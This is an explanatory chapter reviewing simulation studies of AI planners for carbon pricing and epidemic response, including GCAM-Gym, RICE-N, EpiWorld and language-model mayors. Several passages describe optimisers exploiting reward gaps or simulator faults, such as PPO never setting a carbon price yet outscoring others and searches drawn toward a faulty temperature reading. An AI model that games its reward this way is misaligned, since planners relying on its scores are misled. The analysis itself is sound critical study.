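More computing power, with or without a language model, lets planners search more plans and more futures. Sometimes this settles a choice whatever probabilities people believe. Suppose the search found a plan E that costs 4, 6 and 11 in the three futures of the stockpile example. Nobody would then have a reason to keep plan B, which costs 5, 6 and 12. With several measures of success, E would have to do at least as well as B on every one. The possibility of finding such plans is a good argument for using AI in the search.

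Most choices are not like that, and a longer list of plans can even make them harder. Suppose the search instead adds a plan D that costs 20 in the mild and middle futures but only 1 in the severe one. Its maximum regret is 18, too high for it to be chosen. But D reduces the lowest possible cost in the severe future from 10 to 1, which raises plan B's maximum regret from 3 to 11 and plan C's from 8 to 9. A planner who minimizes maximum regret would therefore switch from B to C because of a plan she would not use. More searching will not show whether that is a sensible reason to switch, because that is a question about the decision rule.

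Computing power can help people think about their goals. Nordhaus cites the economist Tjalling Koopmans's warning that nobody should settle on a discount rate before seeing what it implies. A fast model can show the implications of a hundred rates in an afternoon, but people still have to decide which implications they can accept.

Running a model more times doesn't supply the missing probabilities either. If an analyst spreads a million runs evenly over growth rates from 0% to 4%, a quarter of them will have growth above 3%. That fraction results from how she chose the runs, and it would be the same even if growth above 3% were impossible.

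## Simulation experiments on emissions plans

A planner setting a carbon price for each five-year period from 2025 to 2060 has seven decisions to make. With only ten price levels to choose from, there are ten million possible schedules, far too many to run through a detailed integrated assessment model. Researchers have therefore started to use search programs, which test a few schedules and use their scores to choose which to test next.

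### How a program finds a carbon price

Zhang, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *GCAM-Gym*, built a common test for such programs. It uses an integrated assessment model called GCAM. One run has four steps:

1. GCAM starts in 2025, and the program receives 22 numbers that describe the simulated world, including the temperature, each region's emissions and the price of electricity.
2. The program picks a number a between 0 and 1. The software converts it into a global carbon price of 1000 × (e^(3a) − 1)/(e^3 − 1) per tonne of CO2. At a = 0.5 the price is 182, so the program has finer control over low prices than over high ones.
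3. GCAM simulates the next five years and returns new observations and a reward.
4. After seven rounds the run ends in 2060, and the seven rewards add up to the plan's score.

Some programs choose each price as observations arrive, while others set all seven prices in advance. The interface also has controls for low-carbon subsidies, coal closures and carbon removal, but in these experiments only the carbon price had any effect.

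The reward for each period is

r = −0.40 × (T − 1.5)² − 0.30 × 10C − 0.15 × G − 0.15 × 5(E − 0.05)

- T is the temperature in °C. The term counts only above 1.5.
- C is the revenue from the carbon price as a share of economic output, a rough stand-in for what the policy costs.
- G measures how unequal emissions per person are across five world regions, from 0 (equal) upwards.
- E is the rise in the electricity price since the last period. The term counts only above 5%.

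If in one period the temperature is 1.8°C, carbon revenue is 1% of output, G is 0.3 and electricity prices rise by 8%, the four terms are −0.036, −0.030, −0.045 and −0.0225, and the reward is about −0.13. Seven such periods would score about −0.93. Scores closer to zero are better. A loss in 2060 counts as much as one in 2030, so the discount rate is effectively zero.

### Seven systems and 3,210 attempts

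Zhang and colleagues tested seven systems in three settings. In one, they checked whether each system met a 2°C limit in 2060 and at what cost. In another, they recorded every combination of cost and temperature each system reached. In the third, feedback arrived one period late. They repeated each test with ten seeds, numbers that fix a program's random choices.

- CMA-ES, a conventional optimiser, tries six schedules at a time and moves its next six towards the ones that scored best.
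- Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical estimate of the score of every schedule and tries the one that promises the largest improvement.
- A hybrid system starts from ten schedules that a language model proposed and continues with Bayesian optimisation.
- Random search ignores earlier scores.
- PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, practised on a simplified stand-in for GCAM. Its rule then stayed fixed.
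- The language model controller used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the observations and its last three results before choosing each price.
- The last system tried three fixed schedules that people wrote in advance.

The table gives the results for the target-and-cost setting. The score is the average over the middle half of the ten seeds, using the best completed run from each.

| System | Attempts per seed | Best score | Runs completed | Seeds that met 2°C |
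|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 24 | −0.708 | 194 of 240 | 10 of 10 |
| Language model start, then Bayesian | 24 | −0.847 | 178 of 240 | 10 of 10 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 24 | −0.900 | 191 of 240 | 10 of 10 |
| Random search | 24 | −0.918 | 179 of 240 | 8 of 10 |
| PPO | 5 | −0.850 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 10 |
| Language model controller | 3 | −1.045 | 24 of 30 | 6 of 10 |
| Fixed schedules | 3 | −1.229 | 10 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

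CMA-ES had the best score of the four systems with equal budgets, and it also led in the other two settings (−0.724 and −0.708). It also met the limit most cheaply. Carbon revenue in its cheapest successful plans averaged about 0.95% of output over the 35 years, compared with 1.2% for the hybrid and 1.3% for plain Bayesian optimisation. These percentages are rough because Zhang and colleagues have not confirmed that the money units in GCAM's data match. Starting from the language model's schedules did not change Bayesian optimisation's final scores by a statistically detectable amount.

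The unequal budgets rule out a simple ranking of all seven, since a system that keeps its best result from 24 attempts has an advantage over one that gets three. Random search met the limit in eight of ten seeds with 24 attempts each, which implies a success rate of roughly 6.5% per attempt. At that rate, three attempts would succeed in about two seeds out of ten, whereas the language model controller succeeded in six. The controller may therefore have been quite efficient per attempt, although this comparison leaves out the cost of running the language model. The result is also noisy, as the controller met the limit in eight seeds in the cost-and-temperature setting, where its task was almost exactly the same.

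PPO never set a carbon price above zero in 150 runs. Keeping the price at zero scored −0.850, better than Bayesian optimisation typically did, even though the temperature reached 2.256°C and exceeded the 2°C limit every time. This can happen because the reward has no term for meeting the limit. In the last period, ending at 2.256°C instead of 2°C lowers the reward by only 0.13 points, as much as a carbon price that raises 4.3% of output in a single period. Anyone who wants the limit met would have to include it in the reward or reject plans that exceed it.

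In the cost-and-temperature setting, all ten completed runs with fixed schedules ended at 2.415°C, hotter than with no carbon price. This could reflect real physics, since burning less coal also reduces the sulphur pollution that cools the air, or it could be an error in the simulator.

### A fault in the simulator

Zhang and colleagues found errors in their software. GCAM solves for prices at which supply matches demand, and the software checked how closely each solution balanced the two. This check altered the simulator's state instead of only reading it. The measure of imbalance also had a scaling error, and after a failure the software could report the previous year's climate figures as current.

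To measure the effect of the faulty check, the team ran two fixed plans with and without it. Removing the check raised the zero-price plan's 2060 temperature only slightly, from 2.256°C to 2.291°C. For the other plan, which Bayesian optimisation had found, the recorded temperature rose from −0.6625°C to 1.964°C. Under that plan, the simulated air in 2060 contained 114 parts per million of CO2 with the check, far below even ice-age levels, and 468 without it.

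The false reading improved the plan's score. At −0.66°C the climate term for the last period is zero, while at 1.964°C it is −0.40 × 0.464², or −0.086. This difference is larger than the 0.053 gap between the two Bayesian systems in the table.

The fault can also misdirect a search while it is running. Bayesian optimisation tends to try schedules similar to those that scored well, so one false reading may draw later attempts towards the same fault. Correcting the winner's score afterwards would not undo that, because the program would have tried different schedules if the readings had been correct. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a sound comparison needs new searches on a validated simulator, and they leave open whether the faults changed the ranking of the methods. The runs without the faulty check are not a validated replacement either. Zhang and colleagues also have not established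 the baseline for GCAM's temperature reading, so a plan that met "2°C" in these experiments did not necessarily meet the Paris Agreement's goal, which is measured from pre-industrial times.

This was a numerical defect, meaning the code did not compute what the model's equations describe. Researchers have a fair chance of catching such defects, because the same plan gives two different answers or the simulated air loses most of its carbon dioxide. A wrong assumption about the world is harder to catch, because the code computes what the modeller intended, reruns give the same result, and the output looks plausible. A search program exploits both kinds of error equally well, since it uses only the scores.

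### Carbon removal in climate scenarios

The best-known assumption that may be wrong in this way concerns carbon removal, and the debate over it predates the current wave of AI. In the 2010s, modellers used integrated assessment models to find the cheapest ways to keep warming below 2°C. In most of the resulting scenarios, emissions overshot and enormous amounts of carbon dioxide were removed later in the century, usually by growing plants, burning them for energy and storing the carbon underground.

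A model that minimizes total discounted cost will tend to schedule removal later instead of emissions cuts now if future removal is available at a modest price. Suppose removing a tonne costs $200 in 50 years, which is about $17 today at a discount rate of 5%. The model will then put off any emissions cut that costs more than $17 a tonne now, as long as it can schedule the removal instead.

Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters criticized these scenarios in *The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (*Science*, 2016). They pointed out that growing the plants would typically take one to two times the area of India, and that hardly anyone had tried the technology at scale. If governments postponed cuts because of the scenarios and the removal then failed, the world would be stuck with the extra warming. They wanted governments to plan as if removal would not work at scale.

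Modellers replied that these were scenarios, not forecasts or recommendations, and that they had also tested other assumptions. In the 2014 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, ruling out carbon capture and storage raised the median cost of meeting a strict target by 138% among the few models that could still meet it. In 2018 Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues published scenarios for 1.5°C with changes in diet and travel, faster electrification and deeper cuts in greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide. These changes greatly reduced the need for carbon removal but did not eliminate it.

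The reply shows that the models can produce plans with much less carbon removal if someone asks for them. It doesn't fully answer Anderson and Peters, who partly objected to what people do with the cheapest scenario once they have it. An AI system told to find the cheapest plan in the same model would have included the same removal, and would probably have found even more ways to use it because it can search more widely.

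### Regions that negotiate

RICE-N is an integrated assessment model from a group that includes some of the GCAM-Gym team. It divides the world into regions that each look after their own interests, rather than assuming that somebody can set a single global carbon price. In *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained a reinforcement learner for each region and compared two negotiation protocols with a world without negotiations. Under Bilateral Negotiation, regions bargain in pairs. Under Basic Club, which draws on a proposal by Nordhaus, they form clubs and impose tariffs on outsiders.

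Wozny, Renting and colleagues (2023), in *AI4GCC*, set out the club's rules in an entry to an earlier competition:

1. Every five years, each region proposes a level of emissions cuts.
2. Regions accept or reject the proposals, and each commits to the highest level it has accepted. Regions with the same level form a club.
3. A club charges a minimum tariff on goods from regions that cut less. The less the exporter cuts, the higher the tariff. For example, a club at level 9 charges a member of a level 7 club at least 3.
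4. A club also limits its tariffs on regions that cut as much as it does or more.
5. The model simulates five years of economy and climate, and the regions negotiate again.

According to Zhang, Williams and colleagues, both protocols significantly reduced warming with a minor drop in production, and they spread the cost of cutting emissions more fairly. The competition entry reports that simulated warming over a century was 2.09°C with its own version of Basic Club and 4.43°C with no protocol.

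Much of that difference depends on regions keeping their promises. In the basic version, the software holds each region to at least the level it accepted. When Wozny and colleagues let regions break their promises to cut emissions, warming rose to 3.20°C, which removed nearly half of the benefit. They also report that the penalties in RICE-N did not affect the regions' rewards as expected. The 2.09°C result is therefore poor evidence that tariffs would hold a real climate club together, which is the main argument for such clubs.

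The entry may also be unfair to some regions. In 40 runs of the version with broken promises, regions with carbon-intensive economies paid far more to cut emissions (a correlation of 0.94), and regions with little capital paid slightly more. Wozny and colleagues recommend sharing technology and passing tariff revenue to poorer countries, but regions in their version of RICE-N could do neither.

The plain-language summary of *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* presents the simulation as a more realistic way to study negotiations than predictions in which countries follow a prescribed plan. That seems right, but a trained region is still much simpler than a state. Its numerical reward stays fixed for the whole century, and it has no elections, no hostile legislature that must approve a treaty, and no industries lobbying for exemptions. Wozny and colleagues cite the first Trump administration's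 withdrawal from the Paris Agreement as an example of the political obstacles to a club. To reproduce that withdrawal in RICE-N, a researcher would have to change a region's reward during the run.

### Output, temperature and equality

Biswas and colleagues modelled less rivalry between regions so that they could study trade-offs. Their model, JUSTICE, has 12 regions, which all receive the same two rewards, one for a cooler planet and one for higher world output. In each simulated year from 2015 to 2300, every region chooses what share of its emissions to cut and what share of its income to invest, in steps of ten percentage points. They trained the regions with 100 different weightings of the two rewards and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

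The search left 22 policies to choose from. RICE50+, a conventional model used for comparison, optimizes a single measure of welfare and returns a single policy. One JUSTICE policy, called the compromise, did slightly better than the RICE50+ policy on both output and temperature. Its output is a little lower in the near term but hundreds of trillions of dollars higher later.

The margin is hard to interpret because the two models have different climate components. Under the compromise, warming passes 2°C by the end of the 2100s and reaches about 3.5°C by 2300. RICE50+ projects considerably lower long-term temperatures, even though its policy delays most emissions cuts until about 2150. Biswas and colleagues attribute this to its simpler climate model. If they are right, some of the difference between the two policies comes from the climate equations rather than from the quality of the search.

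The policies also differed in how equally they distributed emissions, although the reward did not include equality. Biswas and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which runs from 0 (every region emits the same) to 1 (one region emits everything). Under RICE50+ the index rose to about 0.5 by 2100, while the compromise policy had the lowest average of the policies compared. The policy with the strongest climate protection distributed emissions less equally, possibly because it held down emissions in developing countries that still needed to grow. Equal emissions are only a rough guide to fairness, because a poor region that emits as much as a rich one may still suffer more from heat or pay more to change its power stations. Biswas and colleagues say that fair policy design would need an explicit score for damages and costs.

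Even the compromise would not be feasible as a plan. In the simulation, the regions start cutting emissions in 2015 and can choose any rate in any year. Biswas and colleagues call the drastic cuts infeasible because of geopolitics, the time it takes to replace technology and how hard policies are to carry out. They offer the 22 policies for negotiators to discuss and do not recommend any of them.

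### Faster climate models

Detailed climate models are slow, and reinforcement learning needs many simulated years. In *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lassen, Agriesti and colleagues (2025) criticize RICE-N's climate module as too simple and say that such simplifications are made mainly to save computing time. They wanted to use CICERO-SCM, a climate model that handles 40 gases and pollutants but takes about 0.46 seconds to simulate a year.

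The researchers sped up the simulations with a surrogate, a neural network that learns to imitate the climate model CICERO-SCM. They ran CICERO-SCM on 20,000 emissions pathways from 2015 to 2075 and trained the network to predict the temperature from the emissions. On pathways it had not seen, its typical error was about 0.0004°C. It simulated a year in about 0.0004 seconds, more than 1,000 times faster than CICERO-SCM. Training with the surrogate sped up less, by a factor of 137 for the best versions, because the rest of the program still takes time. At the measured training speeds, ten million steps would take 25 days with CICERO-SCM and under four and a half hours with the surrogate.

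Lassen and colleagues then tested whether a program would learn the same policy from the surrogate as from CICERO-SCM. With four identical countries and one effective way of cutting emissions, they trained with both models, and the countries settled on the same behaviour. With ten different countries and several ways of cutting emissions, training with CICERO-SCM would have taken too long, so they took 1,000 emissions pathways from training with the surrogate and ran them through CICERO-SCM. The temperatures agreed to within about 0.001°C, and the pathways ranked in nearly the same order in both models (a rank correlation of at least 0.98).

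Replaying the pathways that the search program visited is a good defence against the program exploiting faults in the surrogate. An average over random pathways can hide a fault that affects only unusual ones, and the program will favour those pathways if they score highly. However, the test ranked pathways by temperature alone and left out the costs that also entered the reward. Lassen and colleagues state in the longer paper that they do not claim the policies are equivalent, but their 2026 conference abstract concludes that the surrogate maintains the optimal policy.

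A surrogate also copies any mistake in the original. Lassen and colleagues trained theirs with a single setting for how the climate responds to emissions, so its results don't reflect uncertainty about that setting. Precise temperatures also don't make the estimates of damage from warming precise. In their game, damage grows with the fourth power of temperature, so it rises by 144% between 2°C and 2.5°C. If it grew with the square, it would rise by 56%. The choice of exponent matters far more than an error of 0.0004°C.

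Speed makes checking more important, because the top-scoring plan in a larger search is more likely to have come first through an error. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose a planner compares 24 equally good plans and the simulator misjudges each by a random amount, typically 0.1 points. The top-scoring plan will look about 0.2 points better than it is. If she compares a million such plans, the top-scoring one will look almost 0.5 points better than it is, though it is no better than the rest. Real plans differ in quality, so a wider search usually also finds a better plan, but the estimate of its quality becomes less trustworthy.

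### Controllers for solar geoengineering

All of these programs depend on the simulator being roughly right over decades. Some engineers instead design programs that correct themselves every year. The clearest example comes from research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance with sulphur dioxide released high in the atmosphere. Nobody has done this at scale, but climate scientists have simulated it many times.

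In 2017 Ben Kravitz, Douglas MacMartin and colleagues published simulations in which a controller managed the releases at four latitudes. Once a year it compared three measures with their 2020 values: the global average temperature, the temperature difference between the northern and southern hemispheres, and the temperature difference between the equator and the poles. It then adjusted the amount released at each latitude. The controller kept all three measures close to their 2020 values for most of the century, even though the background scenario had very high greenhouse gas emissions. Simone Tilmes and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with 20 runs.

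The controller involves no machine learning. It follows a short rule of this form:

release = planned amount + k₁ × (this year's error) + k₂ × (sum of past errors)

The last term lets the controller recover from a wrong assumption. Suppose the planet needs 1°C of cooling and the engineers expect each unit of sulphur to provide 0.10°C, so they plan to release ten units. In fact each unit provides only 0.08°C, and the planet stays 0.2°C too warm. With k₁ = 0 and k₂ = 2, the controller adds 0.4 units the next year, which removes 16% of the error. If it does this every year, and the temperature responds at once, the error falls below 0.04°C in a decade, even if nobody corrects the estimate of the sulphur's strength. Matthew Henry and colleagues found something similar in 2023. The same kind of controller met its targets in both an American and a British climate model, with different patterns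 of release.

Only part of this method works for an emissions plan. Sulphur cools the planet measurably within a year or two. A carbon price affects investment over decades, and its effect on temperature takes even longer to appear, so a controller that responded to temperature would act far too late. It could respond to a measure that changes faster, such as annual emissions, which is roughly what an adaptive plan with triggers does.

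The controller also corrects only what it measures. It can meet its three temperature targets while the monsoon weakens in a region whose rainfall it doesn't measure. It also depends on aircraft flying every year. If the releases stopped suddenly after decades of rising emissions, much of the suppressed warming would return within a decade or two. The simulations don't include lost wars, lost elections or objections from countries that disagree with the chosen temperature.

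### Taking a plan out of the simulator

A model can contain some errors and still rank plans correctly. If GCAM overstated warming by 0.3°C in every run, the order of the plans from coolest to hottest would stay the same. An error that affects some plans more than others is more serious because it can change the ranking. If a model understates the cost of carbon removal, the plans that use the most removal will rank higher than they should.

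A planner can look for such errors by running the winning plan in a second model built by a different team. If the plan does well in both, its score probably isn't the result of one team's programming mistake. This check is less likely to catch assumptions that many modellers share, such as the optimistic ones about carbon removal. The planner can also have the program search for futures in which the plan fails, as in robust decision making.

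Neither check shows that a government could carry out the plan. In GCAM-Gym, the carbon price can go from zero to 1,000 in five years and back again. The simulation applies the price without a parliamentary vote, and its score does not account for public opposition, such as drivers blockading fuel depots. A modeller could limit how fast the price rises, but would have to base the limit on evidence from outside the model, such as the record of past carbon taxes.

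Simulations can also miss surprises, because someone has to choose the range of shocks to test. A program can try thousands of combinations of the shocks a modeller thinks of, but events can still fall outside that range, as gas prices did with the Seventh Carbon Budget.

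## Simulation experiments on epidemic response

The programs that set carbon prices in GCAM make a new decision every five simulated years. In an epidemic that doubles within days, officials may have to decide again every week, and within a month or so they can often see whether the last measure worked. Researchers have therefore built epidemic planners that work in a loop:

1. The planner receives the latest figures, such as new cases or occupied hospital beds.
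2. It proposes measures, for example closing restaurants or requiring masks.
3. It predicts what would happen under those measures, either with a simulator or by asking a language model for a forecast.
4. If the prediction looks bad, it can change the proposal. Otherwise the measures take effect.
5. New figures arrive a week or so later, and the loop starts again.

Because no government would let an untested program close a city, the experiments below use a simulator to produce the new figures that would come from the population in real use.

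### Reacting and anticipating

*AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026) describes a very simple version of this loop. GPT-5 nano, a small language model OpenAI released in 2025, played the mayor of a city of one million people for a simulated year. Each week the model received the latest case figure and a few memories of earlier weeks. It forecast the next cases, chose a level of business restrictions G between 0 (open) and 1 (shut down), and wrote a short reason for its choice.

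The city is a compartmental model with an extra group for people who have caught the disease but cannot yet pass it on. The transmission rate on a given day is

β = 0.2 × b × (1 − 0.8G) × ε

- b is voluntary caution. In one version of the city, people take no precautions of their own and b is always 1. In the other, b = 1/(1 + 0.0005C), where C is recent daily cases.
- ε is a random number between 0.5 and 1.5.

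People stay infectious for ten days, so the basic reproduction number is 2. In the version without voluntary caution, the mayor has to set G above 0.625 to make an early epidemic shrink. In the version with it, caution alone halves transmission once cases reach 2,000 a day.

By default, the model tightened restrictions only after cases had risen. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan added a paragraph to its instructions explaining in plain language how infections lead to more infections and how restrictions later reduce them. They also averaged the answers of ten copies of the model. The table compares total infections over the year under these changes with the total under a single copy given no explanation.

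| Planner | No voluntary caution | Voluntary caution |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, with explanation | About a third fewer | About a third fewer |
| Ten copies, no explanation | About a third more | Slightly more |
| Ten copies, with explanation | About half as many | About a third fewer |

Ten copies of the model without the explanation did worse than one, so asking an AI planner several times may not make it safer. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan suggest two possible reasons. The one that seems more likely is that averaging makes policy slower to change. The previous week's restriction level was the strongest predictor of the next one, and copies of the same model with the same instructions tend to make the same mistake. The other is that one copy lifting all restrictions can distort the average, but if nine copies choose 70% and one chooses zero, the average is 63%, which is still just enough to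 shrink the epidemic.

The instructions may also have slowed the mayor down. They made an open city the default and gave, for comparison, a figure of 700 flu cases a week in season. But according to the published method, the figure labelled as each week's cases was a daily average, so a week with 4,900 cases would have appeared as 700, no worse than flu. Every planner in the table had this handicap, so the comparison between them is still valid, but the experiment is poor evidence of how well a language model would do with correctly labelled data.

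The explanation was also unrealistically good because it described the simulator's own rules. In the version without voluntary caution, the mayor learned from it that residents ignore the disease until the government acts. Real mayors receive conflicting advice on such points.

### The price of a lockdown

The mayor had to balance health against the economy without any stated exchange rate. Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025), in *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19*, wrote one down. They simulated 300 days in England from August 2020, and every ten days a program chose one of four levels of restriction. Its penalty for each day was

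penalty = y + k × C

Here y is the number of intensive-care beds that Covid-19 patients occupy, and k is the weight on social and economic costs. C depends on the restriction and on n, the number of days in a row that it or something stricter has been in force:

- no measures: 0
- mild closures: 50 × ln(1 + n)
- partial lockdown: 200n
- full lockdown: 800n

On the tenth day of a full lockdown, C is 8,000. At k = 0.2, the lockdown adds as much to that day's penalty as 1,600 occupied beds. At k = 0.8, it adds as much as 6,400, more than the 5,000 that count as a collapse of the health service in the experiment. With k at 0.2, the programs imposed strict measures, and the intensive-care load fell well below its historical level. With k at 0.5 and 0.8, they avoided strict measures, which left more patients in intensive care. Iannucci and colleagues call the formula illustrative and expect policymakers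 to supply their own.

The formula also has a loophole that rewards splitting up a lockdown. Forty consecutive days of full lockdown add up to 656,000 before weighting, while two twenty-day lockdowns separated by a complete reopening add up to 336,000. A program could learn to switch lockdowns on and off for this reason alone, although businesses might find that harder to bear than one long closure.

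Iannucci and colleagues tested two kinds of program. One looks for three thresholds of bed occupancy at which to tighten measures, which makes its policy easy to explain to the public. The other uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of scores. The entry Q(g, a) estimates the long-run reward of choosing measure a when bed occupancy is in range g. After each ten-day period the program adjusts the entry:

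Q(g, a) ← Q(g, a) + α × [R + γ × max Q(g′, a′) − Q(g, a)]

R is the reward for those ten days (the negative of the penalty), g′ is the new range of occupancy, and the maximum is over the measures a′ available next. α sets how fast the program learns, and γ is a discount factor.

The table has 800 entries, one for each combination of 200 ranges and four measures. When the program learned only from the epidemic it was managing, it made 30 updates in 300 days and let intensive-care occupancy rise above the real peak. It did well only after Iannucci and colleagues trained it in the simulator, with 80,000 runs for each of 25 versions of the model before every decision. A program that learns by trial and error depends on its simulator because a single epidemic provides far too few trials.

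Q-learning earned more reward than the thresholds at the two higher weights, which Iannucci and colleagues attribute to its flexibility and speed. Discounting may be another reason. Both programs used γ = 0.95, but the threshold program applied it every day and the Q-learner every ten days. A patient in intensive care 30 days ahead therefore counted for 21% of a patient today in the threshold program and 86% in the Q-learner. In this model, patients who need intensive care enter it about 16 days after infection on average, so the threshold program gave much less weight to the benefit of acting early than the Q-learner did.

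The simulator reproduces England's intensive-care figures closely, but a good fit to one series of data does not show that the rest of the model is right. At the published daily rates, about half of infected, unvaccinated people would enter intensive care, whereas the real share was below 1%. If the program used those rates, it could match the hospital data only by simulating far too few infections, and it would then leave out most of the immunity that people gained from infection.

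### Coordinating between states

*Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave each American state its own language model agent, because neighbouring governments can undo each other's work. The agents exchange risk assessments and planned actions before they decide. In the main experiment, they could change only the timing of travel, not the total number of travellers. For example, if 60,000 Texans were due in Mississippi over six weeks, Mississippi's agent might admit 5,000 a week for the first three weeks and 15,000 a week for the last three.

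In a simulation of Arizona, Mississippi, New Mexico, Texas and Virginia from April to December 2020, the agents' plans led to 25.7% fewer infections and 34.0% fewer deaths than actually occurred. (The abstract gives reductions of 39.0% and 27.0% for an unspecified group of states.) Mississippi and Texas, where real restrictions had been loose, benefited most, while infections in Arizona and Virginia were only about 10% lower. The reproduction number stayed above 1, so the plans slowed the epidemic but did not stop it.

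These are large effects for a policy that only changes when people travel. By April 2020 the virus was already spreading within all five states, so most new cases would probably come from local contact. A second team should check whether its own model also gives travel such a large role. It is also unclear how a state would hold back a quota of travellers at its border, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people may not comply.

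In an alternative test, each agent could halve the traffic from one state it considered risky. Infections fell by more than half in Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas but rose by more than 10% in Arizona and Virginia. Travellers whom one state turned away went to another. This diversion stopped only when every agent restricted the same state, and they did not always do so even though they were communicating. Screening arrivals from one state had weaker but steadier effects.

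Shi and colleagues also simulated 20 states and extended the results by 180 days, reporting 47–53% fewer infections and 58–62% fewer deaths by the end. These projections deserve little weight because they assume that infections and deaths keep accumulating until June 2021 at their average pace in the last two weeks of December 2020. American cases fell steeply after January, and vaccination had begun.

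### A simulator learned from records

The three simulators described above use equations written by people, with numbers fitted to data or taken from earlier studies. *EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaces the equations with a world model. For each state, the model takes three weeks of cases, hospitalisations and deaths, along with the state's population characteristics, its links to other states and the measures in force. It then predicts the following week, and eight such steps produce an eight-week forecast.

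A language model proposes the measures. It works with three sets of aids:

- **Protocols.** Rules in code, drawn from guidance by bodies such as the WHO, identify the phase of the epidemic and limit how strict the measures may be.
- **Surveillance tools.** Standard formulas estimate quantities such as the reproduction number and the severity of the disease.
- **Lessons.** After a batch of simulated epidemics, a second program looks for patterns across at least two states and stores adjustments to the surveillance tools. For example, one lesson lowers the expected effect of measures.

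Memon and colleagues trained the world model on real American data from December 2020 to September 2021, when the Alpha and Delta variants were spreading. They tested it on the Omicron wave of January 2022 and the eight weeks that followed. They also used two synthetic datasets from conventional epidemic simulators, one for Covid-19 and one for influenza. The table shows the reduction in simulated hospitalisations over eight weeks compared with the historical or reference policy.

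| Planner | US Omicron data | Synthetic Covid-19 | Synthetic influenza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best conventional program | 37.5% | 13.9% | 20.9% |
| Language model, basic version | 46.0% | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| With fixed protocols and tools | 48.0% | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| With lessons as well | 59.3% | 22.0% | 33.0% |

In a separate test on synthetic Covid-19 data, Memon and colleagues replaced the language model with a fixed rule that tightened measures as the epidemic got worse. The rule reduced hospitalisations by 21.4%, while the basic language model reduced them by 36.5% at nearly the same average strictness. The language model did better because it chose better times and places for the measures. This is probably the study's best evidence that a language model adds something, because both planners had the same information and faced the same epidemics.

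A more capable language model didn't necessarily plan better. When both models planned with lessons, hospitalisations were about twice as high under OpenAI's GPT-5 as under Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model.

### How far to trust EpiWorld's figures

The 59.3% is the world model's prediction for a policy that nobody tried. The model learned from records in which governments tightened measures because hospitals were filling up, so it has to separate the effect of the measures from the effect of the wave that prompted them. Memon and colleagues give 406 hospitalisations per 100,000 people over eight weeks under the historical policy and 1,544 with no measures. If these figures describe the Omicron test, the real measures prevented almost three quarters of hospitalisations according to the model. That seems high for early 2022, when most American states had few compulsory measures. A model that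 overstates the effect of measures will also overstate the effect of better-chosen ones.

This problem affects the margin over the best conventional program, 59.3% against 37.5%, less because all the programs used the same world model. But the score counts only hospitalisations, and Memon and colleagues trained at least one of the conventional programs with a penalty for strict measures, so that program was optimised partly for something the score doesn't measure.

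A planner can also rank first by exploiting faults in the learned model. To check for this, Memon and colleagues ran the policies for synthetic Covid-19 in the simulator that had generated the data. The ranking of all six methods stayed the same, and the reduction EpiWorld achieved grew from 22.0% to 25.5%. This is good evidence that EpiWorld was not just exploiting such faults. We can infer little about real epidemics from it, however, because the learned model was trained on that simulator's output and shares its assumptions. The same check is impossible for the American data, because nobody can rerun January 2022 with different measures.

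The world model's 95% intervals are much too narrow. They covered only about 68% of outcomes, and if the errors follow a bell curve, they would need to be about twice as wide to cover 95%. For hospitalisations, they covered 73%. If the misses were split evenly above and below the interval, a hospital that prepared for the top of the interval would run short about 14% of the time instead of 2.5%. Forecasts with wider intervals did tend to have larger errors, so a planner could use the width to decide which forecasts to double-check, but not how many beds to provide.

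The lessons cause the most concern for a new pandemic. They transferred well within one setting, as lessons from California and New York reduced hospitalisations in other states by a further 9.0% on synthetic data. But when Memon and colleagues applied lessons from Omicron to a first wave, outcomes became 12.1% worse. They explain that extra restrictions achieved little against Omicron, so the lessons led the planner to expect less from them, which is misleading when nobody is immune. A planner facing a new pathogen would be in the same position, because its lessons would all come from an earlier disease.

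An appendix to *EpiWorld* suggests a less favourable explanation. It describes the test as moving lessons from the world model trained on real data to the one trained on synthetic data. Results in five states ranged from 7.5% better to 29.5% worse. The real-data model predicted too many Omicron hospitalisations and the synthetic one too few, so a lesson that corrected one model's error enlarged the other's. On this account, the lessons partly reflected the models' errors rather than the disease. Adding lessons also produced the increase from 48.0% to 59.3% on the American data, so some of that increase may come from correcting the forecast rather than improving the policy.

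Of 2,640 decisions on American data, 41% fell outside the protocols' limits. Nearly all of these kept masks and testing in place while a wave was receding, which does little harm. About 2% of all decisions, or roughly 50, were unsafe, and Memon and colleagues would pass those to a person for approval. A person could manage that many reviews, provided the software flags the right decisions.

### Comparisons with the real decisions

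The studies of England and the American states compare a planner's decisions in a simulator with those officials made during the pandemic. The planner usually had advantages the officials lacked, as the table shows. The table also includes the mayor because it shares some of these advantages, although its results are not compared with history.

| Experiment | Time simulated | Planner's advantage | Fatigue with restrictions |
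|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mayor | 365 days | Exact figures for new cases, without delay | Ignored |
| Intensive care in England | 300 days | Some rates fitted to later data | Raises costs but not transmission |
| Five American states | About 38 weeks | Numbers of undetected infections and future travel | Ignored |
| EpiWorld on US data | 8 weeks | Lessons from simulated Omicron epidemics | No separate term |

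In the American travel study, the agents' inputs included the number of people in each state who were infected but undetected. No governor could have known that number in April 2020, when tests were scarce. The English programs updated their estimates using only the data available on each date, but Iannucci and colleagues had fixed other rates using hospital data from after the start of the experiment. The programs' inputs also included the actual vaccination record, so a program planning 100 days ahead in October 2020 could have accounted for a vaccine that the UK regulator did not approve until December.

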